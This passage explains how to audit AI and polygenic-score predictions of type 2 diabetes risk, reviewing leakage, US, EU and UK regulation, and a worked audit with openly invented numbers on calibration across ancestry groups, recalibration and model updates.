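In the standard version, the genetic effect only sets the strength that the model predicts before it is given any diagnoses. Training can then fit a person's diagnoses by adjusting the strength directly, so a good fit depends little on estimating the genetic effect accurately. In a simulation of 1,000 people, the estimated genetic effects correlated with the true ones at about 0.80 in the standard version and 0.95 in the version above.

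The published summaries do not isolate the genetic contribution to diabetes prediction. ASCO AI in Oncology reports a one-year AUC of 0.782 for breast cancer, compared with 0.549 for the Gail model, an established risk calculator. The two models differ in their records, statistical method and genetic data. Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* says that the signatures strongly predict future disease, but does not compare results with and without the polygenic scores. An auditor would need that comparison for diabetes, preferably at several lengths of medical history.

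The PRS could be more valuable outside the original hospital. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* points out that predictors based on health records are likely to transfer poorly, because health systems differ in the data they hold and how they record it. A person's genotype, by contrast, is the same in every hospital. The auditor should therefore measure the genetic contribution again wherever a clinic plans to use the model.

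### From better prediction to better health

None of these studies tested clinical utility, which takes a trial in which doctors act on the predictions.

*The GenoVA study* (2023) describes a randomised trial, Genomic Medicine at Veterans Affairs (GenoVA), that gives patients and their primary care doctors polygenic results for six diseases, including type 2 diabetes. The trial compares these patients with patients who have usual care. Veeva's *The Genomic Medicine at VA Study*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists changes in patients' care and the time until a new diagnosis as the two main outcomes over 24 months. The researchers are also measuring costs and whether patients take their medication.

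The trial team does not appear to have published results yet. In April 2026, Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues still described trials of this kind as ongoing.

Even a positive result might only mean that patients who learned they had a high score had more blood tests, which would bring diagnoses forward without necessarily preventing complications. The trial is also small for a question about diabetes alone. *Using genetic testing to assess disease risk in patients* gives an expected enrolment of 1,076. If half of them received their results and a tenth of those had a high diabetes score, only about 54 people would learn that they were at high genetic risk. If 5% of such people would normally be diagnosed within two years, that is about three diagnoses, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

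A disappointing result would be just as hard to generalise, because GenoVA enrols people aged 50 to 70, whose doctors usually have years of weight and blood test records. The study will not show whether a PRS helps a 30-year-old who has never had a glucose test.

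## Laws and guidance that require evidence of validity

In the United States, a laboratory can sell a diabetes prediction through doctors without showing any federal agency that the prediction does predict diabetes. If a company puts the same prediction into software for the public, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards the software as a medical device. A general chatbot that gives the same answer may not be covered by the rules for either laboratories or medical devices. The evidence a developer must provide depends mostly on how it sells the prediction and what it says the prediction is for. The reporting standards and the ACMG statements are voluntary, so they don't oblige developers to provide evidence where the law doesn't.

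### Laboratory tests in the United States

Laboratories that test patients must comply with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. CLIA requires laboratories to demonstrate the analytical validity of their tests but not their clinical validity, according to ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine formerly called AACC. The hypothetical laboratory that read all 50 variants correctly but predicted nothing could therefore pass. ADLM also notes that New York State has its own rules for tests that laboratories develop themselves.

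The FDA does review clinical validity, but it has generally not applied this review to laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. In January 2024, *FDA and CMS Statement* (Shuren and Hughes, 2024) argued that this policy dated from a time when such tests were simple and few. It also rejected expanding CLIA instead, because CMS lacks the expertise to ensure that tests work.

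The FDA issued a rule in May 2024 that would have applied its device requirements to these tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, finding that the agency had exceeded its authority. The FDA did not appeal, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports, and it restored the regulation's earlier wording in September 2025. Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* warns that the exemption is narrow. If one company designs a test and another company's laboratory runs it, the test does not qualify and needs FDA clearance or approval.

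Doctors can already order diabetes risk predictions. MyOme's *Type 2 Diabetes Integrated Risk* describes a test for adults aged 35 to 70 that estimates each patient's absolute risk from about 1.3 million genetic markers, BMI, family history, blood pressure and, where available, a glucose measurement. The company says its polygenic score "accurately stratifies risk across diverse populations", but the product page gives no AUC or calibration results for any ancestry group, and CLIA does not require laboratories to produce them.

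### Tests sold directly to consumers

The FDA is stricter when no doctor is involved. According to its *Direct-to-Consumer Tests*, the agency generally reviews consumer tests with moderate or high-risk medical purposes, assessing their analytical validity, clinical validity and the company's claims. Since 2017 it has had a category for "genetic health risk" tests. A company needs clearance for its first such test and can then add most others without review if it follows the published requirements.

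Those requirements suit tests of one or a few variants. FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) states that such a test "does not determine the person's overall risk of developing a disease", but a company that reports an absolute risk of diabetes claims to do that. The company must also support each reported genotype with clinical evidence. This is manageable for one variant with three possible genotypes, but 20 variants have about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Innolitics' *PTA · Genetic Variant Detection And Health Risk Assessment System* reproduces the full text of the rule, which bars a company from reporting any variant that it reads with less than 99% accuracy. For a polygenic score, a few misread variants hardly matter, and the important evidence is how well the whole score predicts.

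The rule's requirements on populations are mainly about disclosure. A company must publish the expected risks in relevant ethnic groups and explain which population the variants apply to best. The company doesn't have to show that the test works equally well in everyone. The FDA has authorised several tests with a note that they are most relevant to people of European descent. None of the authorised tests on the FDA's list is for type 2 diabetes.

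23andMe sells a type 2 diabetes prediction that it acknowledges the FDA has not reviewed. The prediction uses more than 1,000 variants and leaves out lifestyle and family history. The company's sample report, *Type 2 Diabetes* (2023), estimates that people of European descent with genetics similar to those of a 42-year-old customer have a 55% chance of developing the disease by age 80. In 2013 the US government made the company withdraw an earlier diabetes predictor, along with many other tests, because their accuracy was unproved. When 23andMe launched the present report in 2019, it told MIT Technology Review that the report needed no regulation because it fell under an exemption for low-risk "general wellness" products. The FDA did not answer the magazine's questions about whether polygenic scores qualify for that exemption.

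To qualify for the exemption, a product must pose a low risk and have general wellness as its only purpose, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). That purpose can include encouraging habits that are well known to reduce the risk of a chronic disease. A report that advises a customer to exercise more seems to qualify. It is less clear that a report of a personal 55% risk does, because a customer who received a low figure could take it as a reason to skip glucose tests. The FDA updated the policy in January 2026, but Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* reports that its main principles did not change.

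### Software that interprets a genome

Under US law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets four criteria: it doesn't analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal, it works from ordinary medical information, it supports a health professional's decision without dictating it, and it lets the professional check the basis for its advice.

An AI system that reads genotypes will usually fail the first one. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts genetic sequences and the standard files that list a person's variants as "patterns", so software that interprets their clinical meaning remains a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals also remains a device, whatever data it uses.

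The guidance is less clear on models that combine a finished polygenic score with health records. In one of its examples, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against such software, but would if it also used genomic data without "established relevance" to the recommendation. However, the guidance also treats a single test result as ordinary medical information, and one of its examples of exempt software uses a patient's *BRCA1* status, a genetic result relevant to breast cancer. It does not mention polygenic scores. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, the FDA also deleted wording that had excluded software producing a risk score from the exemption.

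A developer might use this to split its product in two, with a laboratory computing the score under CLIA and separate software combining the score with the patient's records. If the FDA accepted the score as ordinary medical information, neither part would need FDA review, and nobody would have to show a regulator that the final prediction is valid.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing to doctors the data behind the software, the validation results, and any groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. In one FDA example, software fails this criterion partly because the developer doesn't explain whether the development and validation data were independent. These recommendations are sensible, but they leave busy doctors to judge leakage and portability themselves.

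### The European Union

Regulation (EU) 2017/746 governs in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples taken from the body, and the software that interprets them. It covers tests for predisposition to a disease, including diabetes scores. The maker must demonstrate scientific validity, analytical performance, and clinical performance in the population the test is meant for. Human genetic tests are in class C, the second highest of four risk classes, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the evidence before they go on sale. Hospitals that make tests for their own patients are exempt from most of these requirements if they meet certain conditions.

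The AI Act will add further duties for AI systems that need this kind of assessment. Developers will have to use data that represent the people the system is intended for, and state how accurate the system is. These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes that law as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. For AI in medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

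The AI Act's duties may change again before they begin. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device regulations the primary framework for medical AI. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the revision of those regulations to settle how they fit together with the AI Act. Until the Act's duties begin, any obligation to prove that an AI diabetes prediction is valid comes mainly from the diagnostics regulation.

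### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, cover polygenic score tools used in clinical decisions. The government plans to introduce polygenic scores through a new genomics service in England by 2035. But Babb de Villiers, Mills and Wilson (2026), in *Polygenic scores and public health services*, found that no standing body has a clear remit to decide what evidence each use of a score needs. Their report for the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank in Cambridge, draws on a meeting of researchers, clinicians, health service commissioners and ethicists, which no companies or patients attended.

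The UK National Screening Committee evaluates screening programmes, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses health technologies, and NHS England decides which genomic tests the health service pays for. None of their procedures suits a disease with dozens of competing scores that developers keep revising. Babb de Villiers and colleagues suggest that the National Genomics Board consider how to coordinate these bodies.

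Some participants wanted equal performance across ancestry groups to be a condition of use, while others saw unequal performance as a limitation to correct over time. A strict version of the first position would probably rule out every current diabetes score, including D-PRISM, which performs less well in people of African ancestry. The second position would let the health service help some patients sooner, but it could widen existing inequalities.

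The report's main doubt about diabetes scores concerns their utility. A high score would mostly lead to lifestyle advice, and there is a lot of evidence that telling people their risk does not reliably change their behaviour.

### One diabetes prediction sold in three ways

The risk calculator in the calibration section estimated a 38% risk for people of African ancestry with scores 2 SDs above average, but their actual risk was 25%. Suppose its maker offers this prediction through three routes.

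| Route | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that a doctor orders from one laboratory | CLIA requires analytical validity; the FDA generally does not review the test | A notified body assesses clinical performance before sale, unless a hospital's exemption applies | Device rules apply, with no agreed evidence standard for polygenic scores |
| Software that interprets a genome the customer uploads | A device, which the FDA may review before sale unless a low-risk policy applies | Same assessment as for the laboratory test; AI Act duties from August 2028 | Device rules apply if the software is for clinical decisions |
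| Answer from a general chatbot | Probably no duty to show validity | Probably no duty to show validity | Probably no duty to show validity |

The calculator could reach patients in the United States as a laboratory test without its error being corrected. It would satisfy CLIA because the laboratory would read the DNA correctly and get 38% every time. In the European Union, the maker would have to present evidence of clinical performance in the intended population. A notified body would find the error if it asked for calibration in people of African ancestry, but not if it accepted an overall AUC.

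The FDA considers the uploaded-genome version a device because it interprets genetic data and advises the customer directly. New types of device are in the highest risk class by default and need the agency's approval, unless the agency moves them to a lower class. The maker could instead follow 23andMe and call it a general wellness product. No one would then check the 38% figure before customers saw it, unless the FDA objected.

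Device laws apply to a chatbot only if its developer intends it for medical use. The developer of a general assistant can say that it never intended the assistant to predict diabetes. That claim would be hard to defend if the developer advertised genome uploads and personal disease risk estimates, and the software rules would then apply.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when users assemble the prediction themselves. If someone runs the *gwas prs* add-on in a general AI agent, the PGS Catalog, the add-on's author, the AI company and the DNA testing company each supply a part, but none sells a diabetes test. The FDA's software guidance does not discuss this case.

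### Whether to require evidence before sale

The main argument for review before sale is that customers can't detect a bad prediction. Someone who is told their risk is 38% and stays healthy still can't tell whether the figure was right. Meanwhile, errors can do harm, particularly if a person at high risk receives a low estimate and stops having glucose tests. An FDA statement reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society gives a similar example. Shuren and Hughes add that unfounded claims undermine legitimate competition, since a company that pays for careful validation must compete with others that skip it.

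Monitoring after sale could find some errors. If diabetes develops at a constant rate, a ten-year risk of 38% corresponds to 91 cases per 1,000 people in the first two years, and a risk of 25% corresponds to 56. But only about 2% of customers score 2 SDs or more above average, so a company would need some 40,000 customers to have 1,000 with such scores. It would also have to record their ancestry and follow up their diagnoses, and chatbot developers usually do neither.

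Opponents of the FDA's 2024 rule thought it would burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care. AABB, an association for blood banks and transfusion medicine, joined a coalition that made this case. 23andMe's experience lends some support to worries about delay. The FDA took 282 days, from 28 June 2016 to 6 April 2017, to decide on the company's application for its genetic health risk category, although the law allows the agency 120.

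Laboratories mostly objected to the device framework, not to providing evidence of validity. They disagreed with its supporters more about which agency should check a test than about what a laboratory should prove. Their trade association, ACLA (2024), argued that "safety and effectiveness" is the wrong standard for a laboratory service and proposed a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity instead. AMP's *CLIA Modernization Proposal* (2015), from an association of molecular pathologists, called for CMS to set minimum standards for analytical and clinical validity, and for moderate- and high-risk tests to be reviewed before they were introduced.

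Proving the clinical validity of diabetes predictions should take only modest effort. A developer can run its model on stored genotypes from an independent cohort and compare the predictions with diagnoses that doctors have already made. This takes far less time than a trial of whether the prediction improves health. Requiring such a trial before any sale would delay useful tests by years, which regulators could avoid by requiring evidence of discrimination and calibration in each intended population instead.

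Updates are a more serious difficulty because, as Babb de Villiers and colleagues report, any change to a regulated tool in the UK restarts the full approval process. CanRisk, a breast cancer tool that includes a polygenic score, went through that process at considerable cost, and academic teams without sales revenue may be unable to afford it repeatedly. Patients could then be left with an old version even though a better one exists. A diabetes score, for example, might keep weights that work poorly in people of African ancestry while corrected ones await approval.

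A regulator could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance on the test each new version must pass, including the ancestry groups it covers and the minimum results. The regulator would have to keep the test data from the developer and replace them from time to time, so that a company could not pass by luck after repeated attempts.

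## An audit worked through with numbers

The product and results in this audit are invented. The product is a neural network that uses a person's genotype file, age and sex to estimate their percentage risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. A chain of clinics wants to know whether it can rely on these estimates for its patients, most of whom have European ancestry (group A) or African ancestry (group B).

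### The claim and the decision

The auditor first gets the vendor to agree to a claim that can be tested, since "Understand your genetic risk" can't be shown to be false. The agreed claim is that version 3.1 gives the probability that a person aged 40 to 60 without diabetes will develop it within ten years. The clinics plan to offer a yearly HbA1c test to everyone with a stated risk of at least 10%.

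This wording rules out evidence from people who already have diabetes, which would probably make the product look better than it is. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues' catalogue entry lists an odds ratio per SD of 1.68 for existing diabetes in their largest African ancestry cohort, but a hazard ratio of 1.36 for new cases. The two ratios aren't quite the same measure, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

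### Training data and the test cohort

The vendor reports that it trained on UK Biobank and two hospital biobanks, using variants chosen from published diabetes GWAS. The auditor excludes all of these biobanks from the test data, along with the cohorts used in the GWAS.

D-PRISM, the public score used for comparison, needs the same check. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues drew their GWAS data from selected cohorts in three consortia, including the Million Veteran Program and FinnGen, so a test in those cohorts could favour D-PRISM over the product. Ritchie and colleagues took similar care when comparing diabetes scores in UK Biobank, excluding any rival score built from a UK Biobank GWAS and the participants whose data had been used to train their own score.

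The auditor chooses a health study whose volunteers gave blood eleven years ago and have had their HbA1c measured at regular visits since. Nobody had genotyped the samples until now, so the vendor can't have trained on them. With the vendor's help, the auditor also checks whether any of the volunteers are related to people in the training data.

### How many people

Suppose 8% of people develop diabetes within ten years. To observe 200 cases, the auditor needs 200 / 0.08 = 2,500 people in each group. The precision of the observed-to-expected ratio then follows from the number of cases:

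standard error of the log ratio = √((1 − 0.08) / 200) = 0.068

To get the 95% interval, the auditor divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.068), which is about 1.14. The interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.14 times the ratio.

The figure of 200 comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. In current guidance, such numbers are only a starting point. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing how precise each performance measure must be, calculating a sample size for each one, and taking the largest. Its example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Validating that model required 149 events for the AUC, 182 for the observed-to-expected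 ratio and 408 for the calibration slope.

The slope needs the largest sample here too. Riley and colleagues aimed for a 95% interval 0.3 wide. If the product's predicted log-odds have an SD of 0.9, that takes about 3,600 people, including about 285 cases. With 2,500 people the interval would be about 0.36 wide, so a product with a perfect slope of 1 would typically get an interval of 0.82 to 1.18. The auditor accepts this width because it is narrow enough to detect a slope of 0.64 or lower.

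These calculations assume that the auditor knows everyone's outcome after ten years. If the auditor lost touch with 10% of participants, the study would have to start with 2,500 / 0.9, or about 2,780 people per group. Riley and colleagues advise using simulations when follow-up varies, because no simple formula covers that case.

The auditor also sets aside another 1,000 people from each group, for fitting the comparison models and for any recalibration.

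### Baselines and pass marks

The audit compares the product with three other models. The first uses only age and sex, to measure how well the clinics could predict risk without any DNA. The second uses only ancestry, represented by principal components, to measure how well a network could predict risk just by recognising a person's background. The third adds D-PRISM's PRS to age and sex, since there is little reason to buy a prediction that is worse than a free one.

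D-PRISM is a strong comparator because it did best in all four ancestry groups when *Improving type 2 diabetes polygenic risk scores* tested it against scores built with other methods. It is a less obvious choice for South Asian participants of All of Us, in whom the best earlier score had an incremental AUC of 0.068, against 0.061 for D-PRISM, although the difference was not significant.

The catalogue lists the same AUC beside each of D-PRISM's five component files for an ancestry group, presumably because it describes the combined score. An auditor who used only one file and expected that AUC would be testing a weaker score than the published one.

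The auditor writes down the pass marks before seeing any outcomes. For each group:

- The observed-to-expected ratio must be between 0.80 and 1.25, and the calibration slope between 0.80 and 1.20.
- The AUC must be at least 0.02 above that of the age-and-sex model, and no more than 0.02 below that of the model with D-PRISM.
- At the 10% cutoff, the net benefit must be higher than that of the age-and-sex model.

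These numbers are judgments, but their consequences can be calculated. With 2,500 people, a product with a perfect slope would fall outside the range of 0.80 to 1.20 by chance in about 3% of audits. A narrower range of 0.90 to 1.10 would fail the same product in more than a quarter of audits.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, used a margin of 0.1, which was reasonable because he knew the true risks of his simulated patients. He also registered his margins in advance and labelled a comparison inconclusive if its interval crossed a margin. An auditor could borrow that rule and pass a product only if the whole interval for its slope lies between 0.80 and 1.20. But with 2,500 people, even a perfect product would pass less than one time in five. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 6,800 people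 per group. A sample that large might be justified if the prediction led to surgery, but this one leads to a blood test.

Pass marks can also be too low. When the eMERGE network chose its scores, Lennon and colleagues counted a score as validated if its odds ratios were statistically significant in at least two of four ancestry groups. With 200 cases among 2,500 people, an odds ratio of about 1.16 per SD is enough for significance, but it corresponds to an AUC of only 0.54. The network also considered AUCs, effect sizes and possible treatments.

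### The results

The product gives identical answers when the auditor reruns the same files, so the audit goes ahead. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | Pass mark | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk | | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Developed diabetes | | 8.2% (205 people) | 12.0% (300 people) |
| Observed / expected | 0.80 to 1.25 | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.17) | 1.50 (1.35 to 1.67) |
| Calibration slope | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.98 (0.80 to 1.16) | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.78) |
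| AUC, product | | 0.73 (0.69 to 0.77) | 0.66 (0.62 to 0.70) |
| AUC, age and sex | At least 0.02 below product | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| AUC, ancestry only | | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| AUC, D-PRISM with age and sex | At most 0.02 above product | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 people, product | Above age and sex | 21 | 30 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 people, age and sex | | 8 | 32 |

The product passes in group A. Its percentages are about right, and it ranks people much better than age and sex do. It is no better than D-PRISM, so the clinics might reasonably ask why they should pay for it. One reason is that the product already gives an absolute risk, whereas somebody would have to build and test a way to get one from D-PRISM.

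The product fails in group B. The vendor seems to have based its predictions on the rate of diabetes in people of European ancestry and used genetic effects that are too strong for this group. An audit that checked only AUCs would have missed this, because the product's AUC in group B is higher than that of either D-PRISM or a prediction from age and sex.

Ancestry can't explain the product's 0.04 lead in AUC, because adding an independent predictor with an AUC of 0.52 to the age-and-sex model would raise that model's AUC by only about 0.002. Only a sibling test could rule out subtler confounding.

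The net benefit in group B is the most awkward result for the vendor, because the clinics would make better decisions with age and sex than with the product, even though the product ranks people better. The comparison is between the options the clinics actually have, but it is a little unfair to the product, because the auditor fitted the age-and-sex model to people from group B and tested the product as sold.

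If the auditor had pooled the groups, they would have found 505 cases against 400 expected, a ratio of 1.26. That would have looked like a mild, general underestimate, and the obvious remedy would have been to raise everyone's predicted risk by about a quarter. Group A's predictions, which were fine, would then have been too high, and group B's would still have been too low.

### What recalibration repairs

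The auditor estimates a correction for group B from the 1,000 people set aside, about 120 of whom developed diabetes. Suppose it comes out as

corrected log-odds = −0.35 + 0.64 × stated log-odds

The table compares this with a cruder correction that only raises the average to 12%.

| Stated risk | After correcting the average only | After correcting average and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5.5% |
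| 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 41% | 29% |

Correcting only the average makes the highest predictions less accurate. A person with a stated risk of 30% has a true risk of about 29%, but this correction raises the stated risk to 41%.

Before the full correction, the clinics would have offered HbA1c tests to 662 of the 2,500 people in group B, of whom 133 developed diabetes. The correction moves another 730 people above the cutoff, because their stated risks were between about 5% and 10% but their true risks were between 10% and 15%. Of these 730 people, 89 developed diabetes. Net benefit rises from 30 to 37 per 1,000 and is now higher than the net benefit of using age and sex.

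As expected, the AUC in group B remains 0.66. The clinics now have to test 56% of the group to find 222 of the 300 future cases. Far fewer people also get a reassuring result, with only about 7% of group B given a risk below 5%, down from 42% before the correction. To better distinguish future cases from everyone else in group B, the vendor would need more informative genetic data for that group.

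Nor does recalibration settle who should get the correction, and the product has no tested answer for someone with one parent from each group.

The auditor tests the correction in the original 2,500 people, whose data were not used to estimate it. If it passes, the verdict for group B becomes a conditional pass, which allows the clinics to use the corrected percentages as long as they know that the ranking is weak.

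Recalibrating group A as well, for consistency, would be a mistake. Ebrahim studied networks that predict risk from ordinary tables of patient data. When he had developed the models on 3,000 patients, recalibrating them on another 500 increased the average gap between predicted and true risk by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the four he compared, because the correction added more noise than the error it removed.

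### A group with too few cases

The study also includes 250 people of South Asian ancestry, 20 of whom developed diabetes. Even if the observed-to-expected ratio were exactly 1, its interval would run from 0.66 to 1.52. The interval for a slope of 1 would run from about 0.43 to 1.57, so the auditor could not tell a perfectly calibrated product from one calibrated as badly as it was in group B.

A small validation sample can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, with 100 patients in each. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the estimated outcome frequencies ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

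Recalibrating on so few people is risky. In one of Ebrahim's simulations, where 10% of patients had the outcome, recalibrating a network on 100 patients increased its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Flexible corrections that follow the shape of the calibration curve did worst.

The better remedy is to combine this group with similar people from other cohorts. Riley and colleagues also suggest this, and they recommend calculating the expected precision before paying for an existing dataset, in case it is too small to help. The auditor could also test the ranking in people who already have diabetes, since there are more of them, but that evidence would be weaker and would not show whether the ten-year percentages are right.

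Some decisions may need fewer study participants. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) estimates how much a larger study would improve the choice of whether to use a model. In its case study, this approach required considerably fewer participants than estimating calibration precisely. A smaller study might support offering South Asian patients a cheap blood test, but not printing "14%" on their reports.

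Until better data arrive, there is no verdict for this group, and the vendor should not describe that as a pass.

### A vendor that withholds its training data

The vendor could have refused to supply its training list. Moorthie and colleagues note that intellectual property and trade secrets can limit transparency in products with several components. Schumacher and colleagues report that many scores built for research are also insufficiently documented.

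The newly genotyped samples would still be useful, because the vendor could not have had those genotypes when it froze version 3.1. But some of the volunteers might have also joined another biobank that the vendor used, so a small risk of leakage remains.

If the auditor had to use a popular biobank, they could look for leakage indirectly by comparing the product's performance there with its performance in a second cohort. If the product had an AUC of 0.80 in the biobank and 0.73 in the second cohort, the people in the second cohort might simply be harder to rank. But that explanation would be unlikely if D-PRISM, with neither cohort in its training data, had an AUC of 0.73 in both.

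Because leakage inflates accuracy, the auditor can take a failure seriously in a cohort where leakage is suspected, but should not award a pass based on that cohort. Withholding a pass doesn't prove that the product is inaccurate.

### A model updated after the audit

Six months later the vendor releases version 3.2. The verdict applies only to version 3.1, but the auditor doesn't necessarily have to start again.

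The auditor first runs both versions on the same 5,000 genotype files and compares the predictions, which requires no new outcomes. If almost nobody's predicted risk has changed, the old results still hold. If the mean prediction in group A has risen from 8.0% to 9.6%, the observed-to-expected ratio has fallen from 1.03 to 0.85. The share of people whose predictions cross the 10% cutoff shows how many patients the update would affect.

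If the predictions have changed substantially, the auditor repeats the full comparison, preferably in people whose results the vendor has never seen.

The correction for group B needs its own check. Suppose version 3.2 fixes the original problem and now predicts 13% for a person whose true risk is 13%. If the clinics' software still applies the old correction, the report will show 17%.

A model can also become outdated without changing. The covid-19 model had performed well in more than 8,000 patients in London, but Riley and colleagues thought it needed to be validated again once vaccines arrived. New weight-loss drugs could similarly lower the rate of diabetes and leave this product's predictions too high. *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention* cites a European consensus statement that calls for continuous monitoring of validity. The clinics could start by comparing observed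 and expected cases in each group every year, and request a new audit if the ratio falls outside the agreed range.

### The audit on one page

| Criterion | Test | Evidence needed | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable claim | Write down the version, population, outcome, period and decision | The vendor's written agreement | Stop, because there is nothing to test |
| Repeatability | Rerun files; genotype second samples | Duplicate samples and access to the product | Fix this before measuring accuracy |
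| Independent test data | Compare the training list with the test cohort; look for relatives | Full list of training data, including the sources of variants and weights | Discount good results; bad ones still count |
| Discrimination | AUC and detection rate in each group | At least 200 new cases per group | Don't use the product to choose patients; recalibration won't help |
| Calibration | Observed / expected, slope and curve in each group | At least 200 cases, and more for a precise slope | Withhold the percentages until a correction passes in other people |
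| Portability | Repeat the tests by ancestry group and genetic distance | Enough cases in each group, from several cohorts if necessary | Limit the claim to groups that passed |
| No ancestry or family shortcut | Ancestry-only model; comparison of siblings | Principal components; siblings outside the training data | Don't describe the risk as genetic |
| Added value | Age and sex, a public PRS, and whatever else the clinic already knows, in the same people | Predictions from every model, with pass marks set in advance | Use the simpler or cheaper model |
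| Validity after updates | Old and new versions on the same people | Frozen versions and unused test data | Keep the old version in use |
| Clinical utility | A trial in which doctors act on the predictions | Patients' health, not only their test results | Don't claim that the product prevents diabetes |
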